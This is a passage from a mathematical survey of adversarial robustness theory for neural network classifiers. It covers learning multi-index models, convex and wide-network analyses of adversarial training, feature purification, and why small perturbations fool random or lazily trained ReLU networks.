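In simulations with 100 inputs, 100 ReLU units and δ = 1, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues compared this approach with adversarial training of all layers from a random start. The targets were single-index models with a ReLU, a hyperbolic tangent or a quadratic link. Starting from the true direction gave a considerably lower robust risk, and starting from ordinary training kept much of the benefit. They also trained a convolutional network on MNIST against ℓ∞ perturbations, with these accuracies under attack:

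| Radius δ | Adversarial training only | Ordinary, then adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 91% | 93.8% |
| 0.3 | 82% | 87.2% |
| 0.4 | 69% | 75.3% |

The MNIST runs were short, with 11 adversarial epochs in one case and 10 ordinary plus 10 adversarial epochs in the other, so the head start from ordinary training could explain the gap. The adversarial epochs also retrained every layer, so this experiment does not test whether hidden weights from ordinary training are good enough.

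### The cost of finding the directions

The dimension d now matters only in the first phase, where the difficulty depends on the link function. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced a measure of this difficulty called the information exponent. For a single-index model, this is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which the label correlates with the Hermite polynomial of degree j in s = u·x. Gradient descent that uses each example once needs order d examples if j = 1, order d·log d if j = 2 and order d^(j−1) if j ≥ 3, up to further logarithmic factors. Larger j requires more examples because a random starting vector overlaps with u by only about 1/√d, and the average pull towards u is proportional to the overlap raised to the power j − 1. Once the overlap is constant, order d more examples are enough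 to finish learning u, so for j ≥ 2 nearly all the data are used in the first phase.

A ReLU link has information exponent 1, because σ(s) tends to grow with s. The link

h_4(s) = (s⁴ − 6s² + 3)/√24

is the Hermite polynomial of degree 4, so its exponent is 4. The method then needs about d³ examples, or 480 million for 784 inputs.

A different algorithm finds the direction u with far fewer examples, on the order of d. It keeps only the examples with labels above h_4(0), about 0.61, and estimates u as the direction in which they vary most. This works because h_4(s) exceeds h_4(0) only where |s| > √6, so the average of s² over these examples is more than 6, while the corresponding average in any irrelevant direction is 1.

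Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, define the generative exponent q as the smallest information exponent achievable by transforming the labels. For h_4, q is 2. They prove that efficient SQ algorithms need at least about d^(q/2) examples, and give an efficient algorithm that succeeds with order d^(max(1, q/2)). Exhaustive search needs only order d examples, so efficient SQ algorithms need more data than exhaustive search whenever q > 2.

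A network of four threshold units can have q = 4. Let y = +1 if |s| lies between a and 2a, where a = √(2 ln 2/3) ≈ 0.68, and y = −1 otherwise. Among the positive examples, s has mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, as an irrelevant coordinate does, but its fourth moment is about 1.15 instead of 3. Transforming the labels cannot help because they take only two values, so efficient SQ algorithms need about d² examples. The boundary volume of this network is at most 3.2δ, so a target can be robust even when its direction is hard to find.

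The example is also sensitive to small changes. Moving one of the four boundaries slightly gives s a nonzero mean among the positive examples, and q drops to 1. Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) prove in *The Generative Leap* that almost every linear change of the relevant coordinates reduces the exponent of a noiseless model to at most 2. A small random shift of the inputs' mean has an even stronger effect. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) show in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* that it makes any Gaussian single-index model as easy to learn as a linear function.

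With several directions, the learner may have to find them in stages, treating the coordinates it has already found as part of the label while it looks for the rest. *The Generative Leap* shows that the number of examples needed again scales with d as d^(q/2), where q is now the largest exponent over all stages. The lower bound holds for algorithms based on low-degree polynomials. For polynomials, intersections of halfspaces and ReLU networks of any depth, q is at most 2, but for the parity sgn(s_1 s_2 ⋯ s_m) it is m. Order d examples of a fixed ReLU network's real-valued output are therefore enough to find its directions. The sign of the output alone can be harder to learn from, because a ReLU network can also produce the two-label example with q = 4.

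Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues left open whether gradient training could find several directions with fewer than d² examples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, prove that it can for polynomial link functions, provided that all the directions can be detected in a single stage under the chosen loss. The hidden weights start out tiny, and each gradient step multiplies every weight vector by roughly the same matrix, an average of x_i x_iᵀ weighted by a function of the labels. Repeated multiplication suppresses the noise but also the weaker relevant directions, and eventually all the weight vectors point the same way. Stopping after about √(log d) steps balances the two effects. The method needs d^(1+o(1)) examples and d^(2+o(1)) time. A robust learner could draw its hidden weights at random from the span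 this method finds, which would replace the d² term in its sample size with d^(1+o(1)).

These results concern clean or mildly noisy labels. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that strong label noise can make efficient learning much harder even when the generative exponent is small. *Robust Learning of Multi-index Models via Iterative Subspace Approximation* (2025) studies robustness to adversarially corrupted labels, not to perturbed inputs. For well-behaved classes, its algorithm runs in time polynomial in d with a fixed exponent, and an SQ lower bound shows that the dependence on d is qualitatively tight.

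### How much the assumptions matter

The theorem about relevant directions holds for any loss, including classification error, because the proof can fix t at a single value instead of averaging f over t. If the adversary may change only s, the risk of f is the average over t of the risks of f(·, t), so some f(·, t) has risk no larger than that of f. The second phase of the learner, however, uses the convexity of the squared loss. With labels of ±1, a prediction with the wrong sign has squared loss at least 1, so a small robust squared risk guarantees a small robust error, but minimizing one does not necessarily minimize the other.

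Constant m is a more serious restriction. The bounds for general smooth predictors and the exact search are both exponential in m, and finding the directions can be too. Damian, Lee and Bruna give the example

y = s_1² + … + s_(m−1)² + sgn(s_1 s_2 ⋯ s_m).

The squares reveal the span of the first m − 1 directions but not the individual directions, which the learner needs to use the parity. Finding the individual directions is conjectured to take a number of examples exponential in m.

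For ℓ∞ perturbations, step 4 of the proof can fail because the adversary may be able to change s more by also changing t. For example, if u = (0.8, 0.6), a perturbation parallel to u in the ℓ∞ ball of radius δ changes u·x by at most 1.25δ, but the corner (δ, δ) changes it by 1.4δ. For this u, if y = u·x and δ = 1/√2, the best linear predictor has weights (0.45, 0.25), which are not parallel to u.

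Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues conclude from a similar calculation that the optimum leaves the direction u even for small δ, but their formula omits a factor of δ from each of two terms. With both factors restored, if no coordinate of u is zero, u remains the best linear predictor until δ√d exceeds √(2/π). For d = 784, the threshold is δ ≈ 0.028. The theorem does hold for ℓ∞ perturbations if the relevant directions are individual input coordinates. In general, the best low-dimensional representation for these perturbations is unknown.

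Independence is the assumption that images most clearly violate, because neighbouring pixels are often near copies of each other. Suppose y = x_1 and x_2 is almost a copy of x_1. Only x_1 is relevant, but the average (x_1 + x_2)/2 predicts y almost as well, and a perturbation of length δ changes the average by at most 0.71δ, compared with δ for x_1 alone. A robust predictor should therefore use the redundant coordinate.

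### Data that lie near a low-dimensional surface

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, study data with much of this redundancy. Their inputs lie on an m-dimensional surface, whereas the inputs in a multi-index model fill all d dimensions and only the label depends on a few directions. A hidden vector s with m coordinates determines the label probabilities, and the learner sees x = φ(Ws), where W is a d × m matrix and φ is an increasing function applied to each coordinate.

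They compare the robust error of the most accurate classifier with its ordinary error. For ℓp perturbations with p ≥ 2, the difference tends to zero as d grows if

δ·d^(1/2 − 1/p)/σ_min(W) → 0,

where σ_min(W) is the smallest singular value of W. When φ is the identity, changing s by one unit moves x by at least σ_min(W), so an ℓ2 perturbation of length δ can change the recovered s by at most δ/σ_min(W).

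If the rows of W have length 1 and its singular values are all equal, then σ_min(W) = √(d/m). It is then enough for δ to be small compared with √(d/m) in the ℓ2 norm, or with 1/√m in the ℓ∞ norm. Javanmard and Mehrabi cite an estimate of about 14 for the intrinsic dimension of MNIST. With m = 14 and d = 784, √(d/m) is about 7.5 and 1/√m is about 0.27.

The result applies to a classifier constructed using W and φ, and other classifiers may be less robust. For example, sgn(x_1) ignores the redundant coordinates, and the gap between its standard and robust errors stays above a positive constant however large d is. For two Gaussian clusters and the identity φ, Javanmard and Mehrabi show that robust ERM over linear classifiers, with a decreasing convex loss such as the logistic loss in place of the error count, closes the gap without using W. Any part of the weight vector perpendicular to the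 data has no effect on unperturbed inputs but gives the adversary more to exploit, so robust training removes it. The ordinary training loss does not depend on this part, so ordinary training can leave networks fragile in these directions.

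## Adversarial training with convex programs and very wide layers

Adversarial training tries to solve a min-max problem. Given a convex loss such as the hinge loss ℓ(t) = max(0, 1 − t), it looks for the network f that minimizes the average over the training examples of

max ℓ(y_i f(x_i + z)), over all z of size at most δ.

In practice, each round of adversarial training perturbs every training example to attack the current network, usually with PGD, and then takes a gradient step on the weights, treating the perturbed examples as fixed. The attack may miss the worst perturbation, because finding it is NP-hard in general. The loss is also not convex in the weights, so gradient descent may end in a poor local minimum even if every attack finds the worst perturbation.

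Theorists have dealt with nonconvexity by rewriting training as a convex program, making the hidden layer so wide that the loss becomes nearly convex, or assuming enough structure in the data to analyze gradient descent directly.

### One linear model per activation pattern

Swapping two hidden units does not change the function a ReLU network computes, but averaging the weights from before and after the swap can produce a much worse network. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, remove this ambiguity in the order of the units by labelling each unit with the set of training examples on which it is active.

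Leave out the biases, which a constant extra input can supply. A ReLU unit contributes v σ(w·x), and multiplying w by |v| turns v into 1 or −1, so a unit amounts to a vector and a sign. Let S be the set of training examples on which the unit is active. On those examples its output is linear in its vector, and on the others it is zero. Two units with the same set and the same sign can be merged by adding their vectors, since the sum is active on the same examples. Each set S therefore needs only one vector p_S for the sign +1 and one vector q_S for the sign −1. The network's value at example i is θ_i·x_i, where

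θ_i = the sum of p_S − q_S over all sets S that contain i.

The constraints are p_S·x_i ≥ 0 for i in S and p_S·x_i ≤ 0 for all other i, and the same for q_S. Everything is linear in the unknown vectors, so minimizing a convex loss is now a convex problem.

Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty of β/2 times the sum of all squared weights. For a single unit, this penalty is smallest when |v| = ‖w‖₂, where it equals β|v|‖w‖₂. In the new variables, the penalty is β times the sum of all ‖p_S‖₂ and ‖q_S‖₂. Merging units never increases this penalty. The convex program therefore has the same minimum as the original problem if the network has at least as many units as the solution has nonzero vectors. Some solution has at most N + 1 nonzero vectors.

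The difficulty has moved into the number of sets S. Each training example defines a hyperplane in the space of weight vectors, and these N hyperplanes cut the space into at most

2·(C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, r−1))

regions, where C denotes binomial coefficients and r ≤ d is the rank of the data. This is the same kind of count as in the exact attack, with training examples in place of hidden units. For 100 examples there are at most 200 patterns in 2 dimensions, but about 4 trillion in 10. The running time that Pilanci and Ergen give is of order d³r³(N/r)^(3r), which is polynomial in N for fixed r.

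An exponent that grows with the dimension is probably unavoidable. Suppose every label is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. The all-zero network is then optimal exactly when no unit vector u makes Σ σ(x_i·u) larger than β, because otherwise adding a neuron with small weights in the direction u would lower the objective. The largest value of this sum is the length of the longest vector that can be formed by adding some of the x_i. Finding this length is W[1]-hard in d, as in the ℓ2 attack, so even without an adversary it is hard to decide whether the zero network is optimal.

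### Leaving out most of the patterns

Pilanci and Ergen suggest drawing random weight vectors and keeping only the patterns they produce. The smaller program is still convex, but its minimum may be higher than the full program's. Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) show in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* that if at least (N + 1)/(ψξ) − 1 patterns are sampled, then with probability at least 1 − ξ, the chance that one more random pattern would lower the loss is at most ψ.

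This number grows only linearly with N, but the theorem does not bound the distance to the true minimum, because a pattern that random sampling almost never produces could still lower the loss substantially. In an experiment with 40 points in the plane, the loss hardly improved beyond 128 patterns. For those numbers, the theorem's guarantee is weak (ψ = ξ = 0.57). Bai and colleagues compare 128 with an upper bound of 11,239 patterns, but the exact formula gives at most 80 without biases and 1,562 with them, so the saving is smaller than it appears.

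Reaching the global minimum is also not always desirable. Bai and colleagues trained networks on the MNIST digits 2 and 8 with 24 patterns, the squared loss and no perturbations. A general-purpose convex solver reduced the training loss to 1.1, and the resulting network classified 71% of the test images correctly. Ten iterations of a faster method ended with a training loss of 223, but the resulting network classified 98.9% of the test images correctly.

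### Adding the adversary to the convex program

When an adversary moves a training example, some units may switch on or off, and the linear description of the network no longer holds. Bai and colleagues forbid this. For ℓ∞ perturbations they require

p_S·x_i ≥ δ‖p_S‖₁ for i in S, and p_S·x_i ≤ −δ‖p_S‖₁ for all other i,

and the same for q_S. By the dual-norm formula for halfspaces, this keeps the hyperplane where a unit switches out of the perturbation box of every training example. Inside each box the network is then linear, and the worst hinge loss at example i is

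max(0, 1 − y_i θ_i·x_i + δ‖θ_i‖₁).

This is convex in the unknown vectors, so one convex program replaces both the attack and the training. Bai and colleagues also list patterns that arise only on perturbed data. There could be up to 2^N of these patterns, but they are unnecessary because the constraints force their vectors to be zero.

The program's hinge loss equals the worst-case training loss of the network it returns, even if the learner samples patterns. However, a better network may have units that switch inside a box, so the program's minimum is only an upper bound on the minimum of the min-max problem.

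The gap can be large. Place 16 positive examples along the border of the square with corners (±1, ±1), spaced 0.5 apart, and 16 negative examples at the origin, and let δ = 0.3. The network 20(|x1| + |x2| − 0.65) has zero hinge loss under every allowed perturbation. But the boxes of the positive examples overlap and cover the whole border. Any line with examples on both sides crosses the border and so cuts through a box. Every unit the constraints allow is therefore active on all the examples or on none, so the network is linear on the training data. The positive examples average to the origin, so a linear function has an average hinge loss of at least 1, no better than the zero network.

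### Polynomial activations

Polynomial units have no activation patterns for a perturbation to change. *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci, 2024) uses σ(t) = 0.09t² + 0.5t + 0.47, a quadratic approximation to the ReLU. The hidden weight vectors have length 1, and the penalty on the output weights v_j is β Σ|v_j|.

The units with positive output weights enter the network only through the matrix

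Z = Σ v_j (w_j, 1)(w_j, 1)ᵀ,

where (w_j, 1) is w_j with an extra coordinate 1. This matrix is positive semidefinite, and because each w_j has length 1, the trace of its first d rows and columns equals its last diagonal entry. Conversely, any such matrix splits into as many units as its rank. A second matrix Z′ describes the units with negative output weights, and the network's value is linear in Z and Z′. The worst ℓ2 perturbation of a quadratic has an exact certificate with one number μ_i per example, as in the quadratic learner with γ = 1, so the whole min-max problem becomes a single SDP.

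This SDP is exact as long as the network has at least rank Z + rank Z′ units, which is at most 2(d + 1). Unlike the learner for robustly realizable data, it still returns a network when no classifier fits the data robustly. This does not contradict the hardness of agnostic learning, because the SDP minimizes the hinge loss rather than the number of errors.

Kuelbs and colleagues solved the SDP on a data set of breast tumours, with an ℓ2 radius of 1.5. They compared the resulting network with one of the same kind trained by ordinary convex training. They attacked both with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every coordinate by δ in the direction of the gradient's sign.

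| ℓ∞ radius of the attack | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 0.5 | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| 0.7 | 44.3% | 82.1% |
| 0.9 | 15.0% | 76.4% |

FGSM takes only one step and can miss the worst perturbation for a quadratic, so the accuracies under attack are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. The gain also depends on the training radius. At radii above about 2.3, the balls around examples of different classes overlapped so much that the network predicted the majority class everywhere.

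Kuelbs and colleagues also retrained the last two layers of an image classifier with the ReLU program, using 500 sampled patterns. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, accuracy under perturbations of 8/255 per pixel rose from 17% to 40%. The program's guarantee does not extend to this experiment, because the adversary perturbed the image rather than the input to the last two layers, and because penalties replaced the constraints.

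### Why very wide networks are nearly linear in their weights

Gradient descent on the original weights also behaves well if the hidden layer is wide enough. Consider the network

f(x) = (a_1 σ(w_1·x) + … + a_k σ(w_k·x))/√k

for inputs of length 1. The signs a_j are random and stay fixed, and training changes only the hidden weights w_j, which start as standard Gaussian vectors. Let R be the Euclidean length of the total change in all the hidden weights together. If the slope of σ is at most 1, f can change by up to R, and it suffices for each unit to move by R/√k. Fitting the labels therefore takes only a tiny movement of each unit when k is large.

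Over such a small movement, each unit's slope hardly changes. If the slope of σ changes at a rate of at most 1, f differs from its linear approximation in the weights by at most R²/(2√k). With a million units and R = 10, each unit moves by about 0.01 and f can change by up to 10, but the linear approximation is off by at most 0.05. The bound holds for all inputs at once, including perturbed ones. A convex loss of a linear function of the weights is convex in the weights, so the training loss is nearly convex within distance R of the starting point.

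Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, combine this with an argument from online learning. Let W_t be the weights in round t and L_t(W) the loss of weights W on the perturbed examples that the attack produced in that round. Compare W_t with any fixed weights W\* within distance R of the start. If the loss were exactly convex, a gradient step of size η would reduce the squared distance to W\* by at least

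2η(L_t(W_t) − L_t(W\*)) − η²G²,

where G bounds the length of the gradient. The loss L_t(W\*) is at most the worst-case robust loss of W\*. So as long as L_t(W_t) exceeds that robust loss by more than ε, and η is at most ε/G², every round reduces the squared distance by at least ηε. The squared distance starts at R² or less and cannot become negative, so this lasts for at most R²/(ηε) rounds.

For smooth activations, Gao and colleagues prove that a width of order R⁴/ε² makes the loss close enough to convex for this argument. Then, in at least one round, the training loss under the attack is at most ε above the lowest robust loss of any network within distance R. They prove a similar theorem for ReLU networks of any depth, with larger widths and a step that projects the weights back towards their initial values.

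### What the convergence theorem promises

The theorem holds for every attack, even one that leaves all inputs unchanged, in which case it only implies that the ordinary training loss becomes small. If training uses PGD, the theorem implies that PGD largely fails against the trained network on the training examples, but a stronger attack may succeed. A guarantee against all perturbations would require an exact search for the worst perturbation in every round, so the first difficulty of the min-max problem remains.

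The guarantee is also useful only if some network near the starting point has a small robust loss. Gao and colleagues prove that one exists if the layer is wide enough. For the activation max(0, t)², their proof requires a width of order (1/ε)^(d+1), up to a logarithmic factor and a constant that depends on the data. With ε = 0.1 and input dimension d = 10, (1/ε)^(d+1) is already 10¹¹.

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, replaced the exponential dependence on d with a polynomial one, for ReLU units and without the projection step. They assume that any two training inputs, which again have length 1, are at least s apart, where s > 2δ. With κ = s(s − 2δ), their theorem requires a width polynomial in

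d and (N/ε)^(1/κ).

Adversarial training then reaches a training loss of at most ε under the attack it uses, in a number of rounds polynomial in (N/ε)^(1/κ).

Their proof writes down a function that fits the training data robustly:

F(x) = y_1 q(x_1·x) + … + y_N q(x_N·x).

Here q is a polynomial that is close to 1 when x lies within δ of x_i and close to 0 when x is at least s − δ away. For unit vectors, these distances correspond to inner products of at least 1 − δ²/2 and at most 1 − (s − δ)²/2, respectively. These two bounds differ by κ/2, and a polynomial of degree (24/κ)·ln(48N/ε) can change from near 0 to near 1 over that gap. A wide ReLU network close to its initialization can then approximate F.

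The linear approximation has to hold at every perturbed input, not just at N fixed points. Zhang and colleagues show that it fails at a given input with probability at most about e^(−k^(1/3)). Once k is polynomial in d, this is small enough for a union bound over a fine grid on the sphere, which has about e^(d·log k) points.

The polynomial bound is too large to be practical. Random inputs of the kind Zhang and colleagues consider are about 1.22 apart, so δ = 0.05 gives κ ≈ 1.38. Their bound on the coefficients of q, which the width depends on, then grows like the 72nd power of 48N/ε. The separation assumption also excludes near-duplicates with the same label, even though these are harmless to a robust classifier. Zhang and colleagues suggest discarding a few such examples and counting them as errors.

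Both theorems concern only the training loss, which can be low even for a function that fails on new inputs, such as F. If the inputs are random and d is large, a new input is about as far from every training example as the training examples are from each other, so F is close to zero there and gives no useful prediction.

### How much capacity robust fitting needs

Gao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the VC dimension needed for robust fitting. Suppose that, for every N points more than 2δ apart in the ℓ2 norm and every labelling of them, some classifier in the class is correct throughout the ball of radius δ around each point. Then the class has VC dimension at least about Nd/2. Four-layer networks can fit the points alone with a VC dimension of order N log N.

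The proof builds N/2 widely separated clusters. A cluster has d points, each displaced from a common centre by a tiny amount along a different coordinate axis. For any labelling of a cluster, a hyperplane through the centre separates the positive points from the negative ones. The proof places one ball of radius δ on each side of this hyperplane, almost touching it. At the scale of the displacements, a ball's surface is nearly flat, so one ball can contain all the positive points and the other all the negative ones. Because the class can robustly fit the centres of these N balls, it can give all Nd/2 points the chosen labels.

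The VC dimension of a two-layer ReLU network is at most of order kd·log(kd), so robust fitting in this sense needs a width of order N, up to a logarithmic factor. The same calculation for ordinary fitting gives only N/d. For 60,000 images with 784 pixels each, N is 60,000 and N/d is about 77. The bound applies to architectures that can robustly fit every separated data set, and a particular data set may need far fewer units.

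### Feature purification on sparse data

In the wide-layer theorems, the hidden weights stay close to their random starting values. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, analyse two-layer ReLU networks whose hidden weights change substantially, and they obtain a guarantee for new inputs and for all perturbations. In exchange, they assume a specific model of the data, called sparse coding:

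x = Mz + noise,

where M is an orthogonal d × d matrix and z is a hidden vector with independent coordinates. Only about m of the d coordinates of z are nonzero, with m below √d, and the nonzero ones have size between 1/√m and 1. The label is the sign of w\*·z, where all coordinates of w\* have roughly the same size.

They prove that ordinary gradient descent from a random start produces a network with nearly perfect accuracy on new data but almost no robust accuracy at a certain small radius. More data, weight decay or longer training does not help. Adversarial training with a single-step gradient attack, however, gives nearly perfect robust accuracy against every perturbation of that radius. The weakness of the training attack, which limits the theorem of Gao and colleagues, does not prevent robustness on these data.

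A simplified instance shows why a robust classifier exists and why it needs hidden units. Let M be the identity, d = 10,000 and w\* = (1, …, 1), with no noise. Suppose 15 coordinates of z are 0.2, 10 are −0.2 and the rest are 0. The linear classifier that sums all the coordinates has the value 1. Lowering every coordinate by 0.0001 brings the sum to zero, and this perturbation has Euclidean length only 0.01, compared with a length of 1 for the input. Now consider the network

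Σ (σ(x_i − 0.1) − σ(−x_i − 0.1)),

which ignores every coordinate smaller than 0.1. Its value is 5·0.1 = 0.5. A perturbation of length δ ≤ 0.1 cannot activate any of the 9,975 empty coordinates, and on the other 25 it can change the sum by at most 5δ. The adversary therefore needs a length of 0.1, which is ten times as much.

Ordinary training learns units that respond to individual columns of M, but each gradient step also adds a little of every column to every unit, because every coordinate of z is slightly correlated with the label. Allen-Zhu and Li call this addition a dense mixture. A clean input has few nonzero coordinates in z and barely overlaps with the mixture, so accuracy does not suffer, but an adversary can perturb the input along the mixture and shift many units at once. Adversarial training removes the mixture and leaves most of each weight vector unchanged, which is the "purification"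 of the title. The mixture comes from the data and gradient descent, not from the random initialization, so the same perturbations also fool other networks trained independently on such data.

Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that no linear classifier, low-degree polynomial or linearized version of their network can achieve meaningful robust accuracy at this radius, even though the clean data are linearly separable. This is consistent with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, because a network close to its linear approximation may fit a finite training set robustly but still be fragile on new inputs from the same distribution.

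The label in this model depends on x only through the single direction Mw\*. But the theorem that a robust predictor needs only the relevant directions does not apply, because in sparse data the remaining coordinates are not independent of this direction. A robust classifier has to use all d columns of M to tell real signals from small perturbations. The learner for multi-index models could also freeze its hidden weights after ordinary training, but on sparse data the hidden weights still need a small correction.

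Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar pattern in deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10. In a 34-layer residual network, ordinary training gave over 80% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. Adversarial training starting from those weights gave over 65% on clean images and over 42% under attack. Most weight vectors kept nearly the same direction during adversarial training, although ordinary training had moved them far from their random starting values. Their proof covers only the two-layer case.

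## Networks whose adversarial perturbations are easy to find

Finding the worst perturbation of a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard, yet a few gradient steps are often enough to fool a real network. This is possible because the hardness proofs use carefully chosen weights. In the signed cut network, for example, every hidden unit switches exactly at the attacked input, so f is not linear in any neighbourhood of it. Networks with random weights, or trained by any of several standard methods, are much simpler near a typical input.

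### One gradient step on a random network

Consider again the network

f(x) = (a_1 σ(w_1·x) + … + a_k σ(w_k·x))/√k

with random signs a_j. Let the input have length √d, so that its coordinates have size about 1, and draw each coordinate of each w_j from a Gaussian with variance 1/d. Every w_j then has length about 1, and w_j·x is a standard Gaussian variable X.

Because the signs are random, the cross terms in f(x)² cancel on average. The mean of f(x)² is therefore the mean of σ(X)², which is 1/2 for ReLU units. The gradient with respect to the input is

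∇f(x) = (a_1 σ′(w_1·x) w_1 + … + a_k σ′(w_k·x) w_k)/√k.

By the same calculation, the squared length of the gradient has mean 1/2. So |f(x)| and the length of the gradient are both typically about 0.7, whatever d and k are.

If f were linear, a step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂ along the gradient, in the direction that shrinks |f|, would reach the decision boundary. This ratio behaves roughly like the absolute value of a standard Gaussian, so a step of length 2 would flip the answer of about 95% of random networks. An input with 784 coordinates has length √784 = 28, so this step is about 7% of the input's length. An ℓ∞ attack that changes f by the same amount changes each coordinate by only about 0.09.

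The network is nearly linear over such distances. For smooth units, the second derivative of f in a fixed direction u is a sum of the terms a_j (w_j·u)² σ″(w_j·x)/√k. Each (w_j·u)² is about 1/d and the signs are random, so the sum is of order 1/d. In the worst direction, the second derivative can be about √d times larger, which makes it of order 1/√d. Moving a distance R therefore changes the gradient by at most about R/√d, up to logarithmic factors, which is negligible when R is much smaller than √d. A ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, but a perturbation of length 1 changes w_j·x by only about 1/√d. When d = 784, such a perturbation in a fixed direction switches about 1% of the units on or off.

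The same estimate limits every other perturbation, because none can do much better than a gradient step within a ball where the gradient hardly changes. The ratio |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂ is then nearly the exact distance to the decision boundary, so for random weights the radius loss factor γ tends to 1 as d grows. This holds with high probability over the weights, which is weaker than proving that a given network is robust.

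Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) show in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* that these attacks are about as small as possible. On the scale used here, their matching bounds imply that a random two-layer ReLU network has an ℓ2-Lipschitz constant of constant order and an ℓ∞-Lipschitz constant of order √d. Wherever |f(x)| is about 0.7, changing the sign of f(x) therefore takes an ℓ2 perturbation of at least constant order or an ℓ∞ perturbation of at least order 1/√d.

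### Widths and activations

Three papers proved versions of this for a fixed input and random weights, each with fewer restrictions than the one before. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) covers networks whose hidden width k is much smaller than the input dimension d. The random weight vectors are then almost orthogonal, so the contributions of different units to the gradient cannot cancel. The gradient's length stays at least a constant near the input x, and following the gradient over a distance of order √(log d) flips the network's answer.

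Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one gradient step of constant length is enough to find adversarial examples for networks with wider layers. For ReLU units, they note that a step along a_1 w_1 + … + a_k w_k also works. This direction does not depend on the input, so one perturbation, with its sign adjusted, can fool the network on many inputs.

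Their proof controls the gradient on a whole ball around x using a fine grid of points, which limits the width of the networks it covers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes this limit by following f only along the gradient. The hidden units' outputs at x depend only on the components of the weight vectors parallel to x. The orthogonal components are independent of these outputs, so the new proof can treat them as freshly drawn Gaussians.

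| Result | Activation | Width k | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU | much smaller than d | many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | smooth | large, but subexponential in d | one gradient step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU | from about d·log² d to e^(d^0.24) | one gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | continuous, with a derivative of at most polynomial growth | any width that tends to infinity with d | one gradient step |

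The length of the input matters for some activations. Montanari and Wu give the example σ(t) = max(0, t − 1) with inputs much shorter than √d. With high probability, every w_j·x is then close to zero and every unit outputs zero, so a small perturbation does not change the network's output. For ReLU units without biases, the length doesn't matter, because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number.

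*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the results to networks of any constant depth whose layer widths are polynomially related. All these theorems describe networks before training. Daniely and Schacham also trained networks with 100 units per hidden layer to classify MNIST digits as even or odd, with images rescaled to Euclidean norm 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units, which is the scale the theory predicts for random weights.

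### Training that stays close to the random start

Very wide networks can fit their training data while each hidden weight vector moves only slightly, which is called lazy training. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) shows that such networks are still vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations, as they were at random initialization. The paper uses inputs of length 1 and standard Gaussian initial weights. This is equivalent to using inputs of length √d after rescaling, with a constant step for those inputs becoming a step of order 1/√d.

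Suppose that each w_j moves by at most C/√k during training, for a constant C. The output then changes by at most C, and only about √k of the k units can switch at a given input. The gradient therefore keeps a length of order √d, and one gradient step of length O(1/√d) flips the network's prediction. With high probability over the random initialization, this holds simultaneously for all networks whose weights stay within this distance, however they were trained. As Wang and colleagues point out, such networks include those trained adversarially.

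This is compatible with the convergence theorems for wide networks, in which adversarial training can make the robust training loss small at a constant radius δ, because those theorems allow the weights to move further. When the hidden weights together move a distance R, f changes by at most R. But for a small constant δ, the random starting network already varies by about δ√(d/2) within distance δ of x. To give the same answer throughout this ball, the trained network has to cancel or outweigh that variation, so R must be at least about δ√(d/2) minus a constant. For δ = 0.1 and d = 10,000, δ√(d/2) is about 7.

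The theorem on lazy training assumes that R stays below a constant as d grows. The convergence theorems allow R to grow but require a layer wide enough that each unit still moves very little. Another way to avoid the obstacle is to start with pairs of identical units whose output weights cancel. The starting network is then zero everywhere, so there is no initial variation to overcome. The fragility theorem does not apply to this network because it requires independent signs.

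The theorem also requires a width between about d^2.4 and e^(d^0.24). Ignoring constants, no width satisfies both bounds until d reaches about 3 million. Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect appears at much smaller d. They trained two-layer networks to separate the MNIST digits 0 and 1, at resolutions from 25 to 784 pixels, and robust accuracy dropped sharply at a perturbation radius of about 1/√d. Robust accuracy rose when they let the weights move further from their initial values.

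### Small weights do not mean a distant boundary

Moving far from the random start does not guarantee robustness either. Consider gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss. Once it classifies all the training data correctly, the weights keep growing, but their direction settles. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved that the limiting direction satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of the following problem:

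minimize the sum of all squared weights and biases

subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

This preference among the many networks that fit the data is an example of implicit bias. For a halfspace without a bias term, the same problem yields the support vector machine, which maximizes the distance from the boundary to the nearest data point. In a two-layer network, keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the data.

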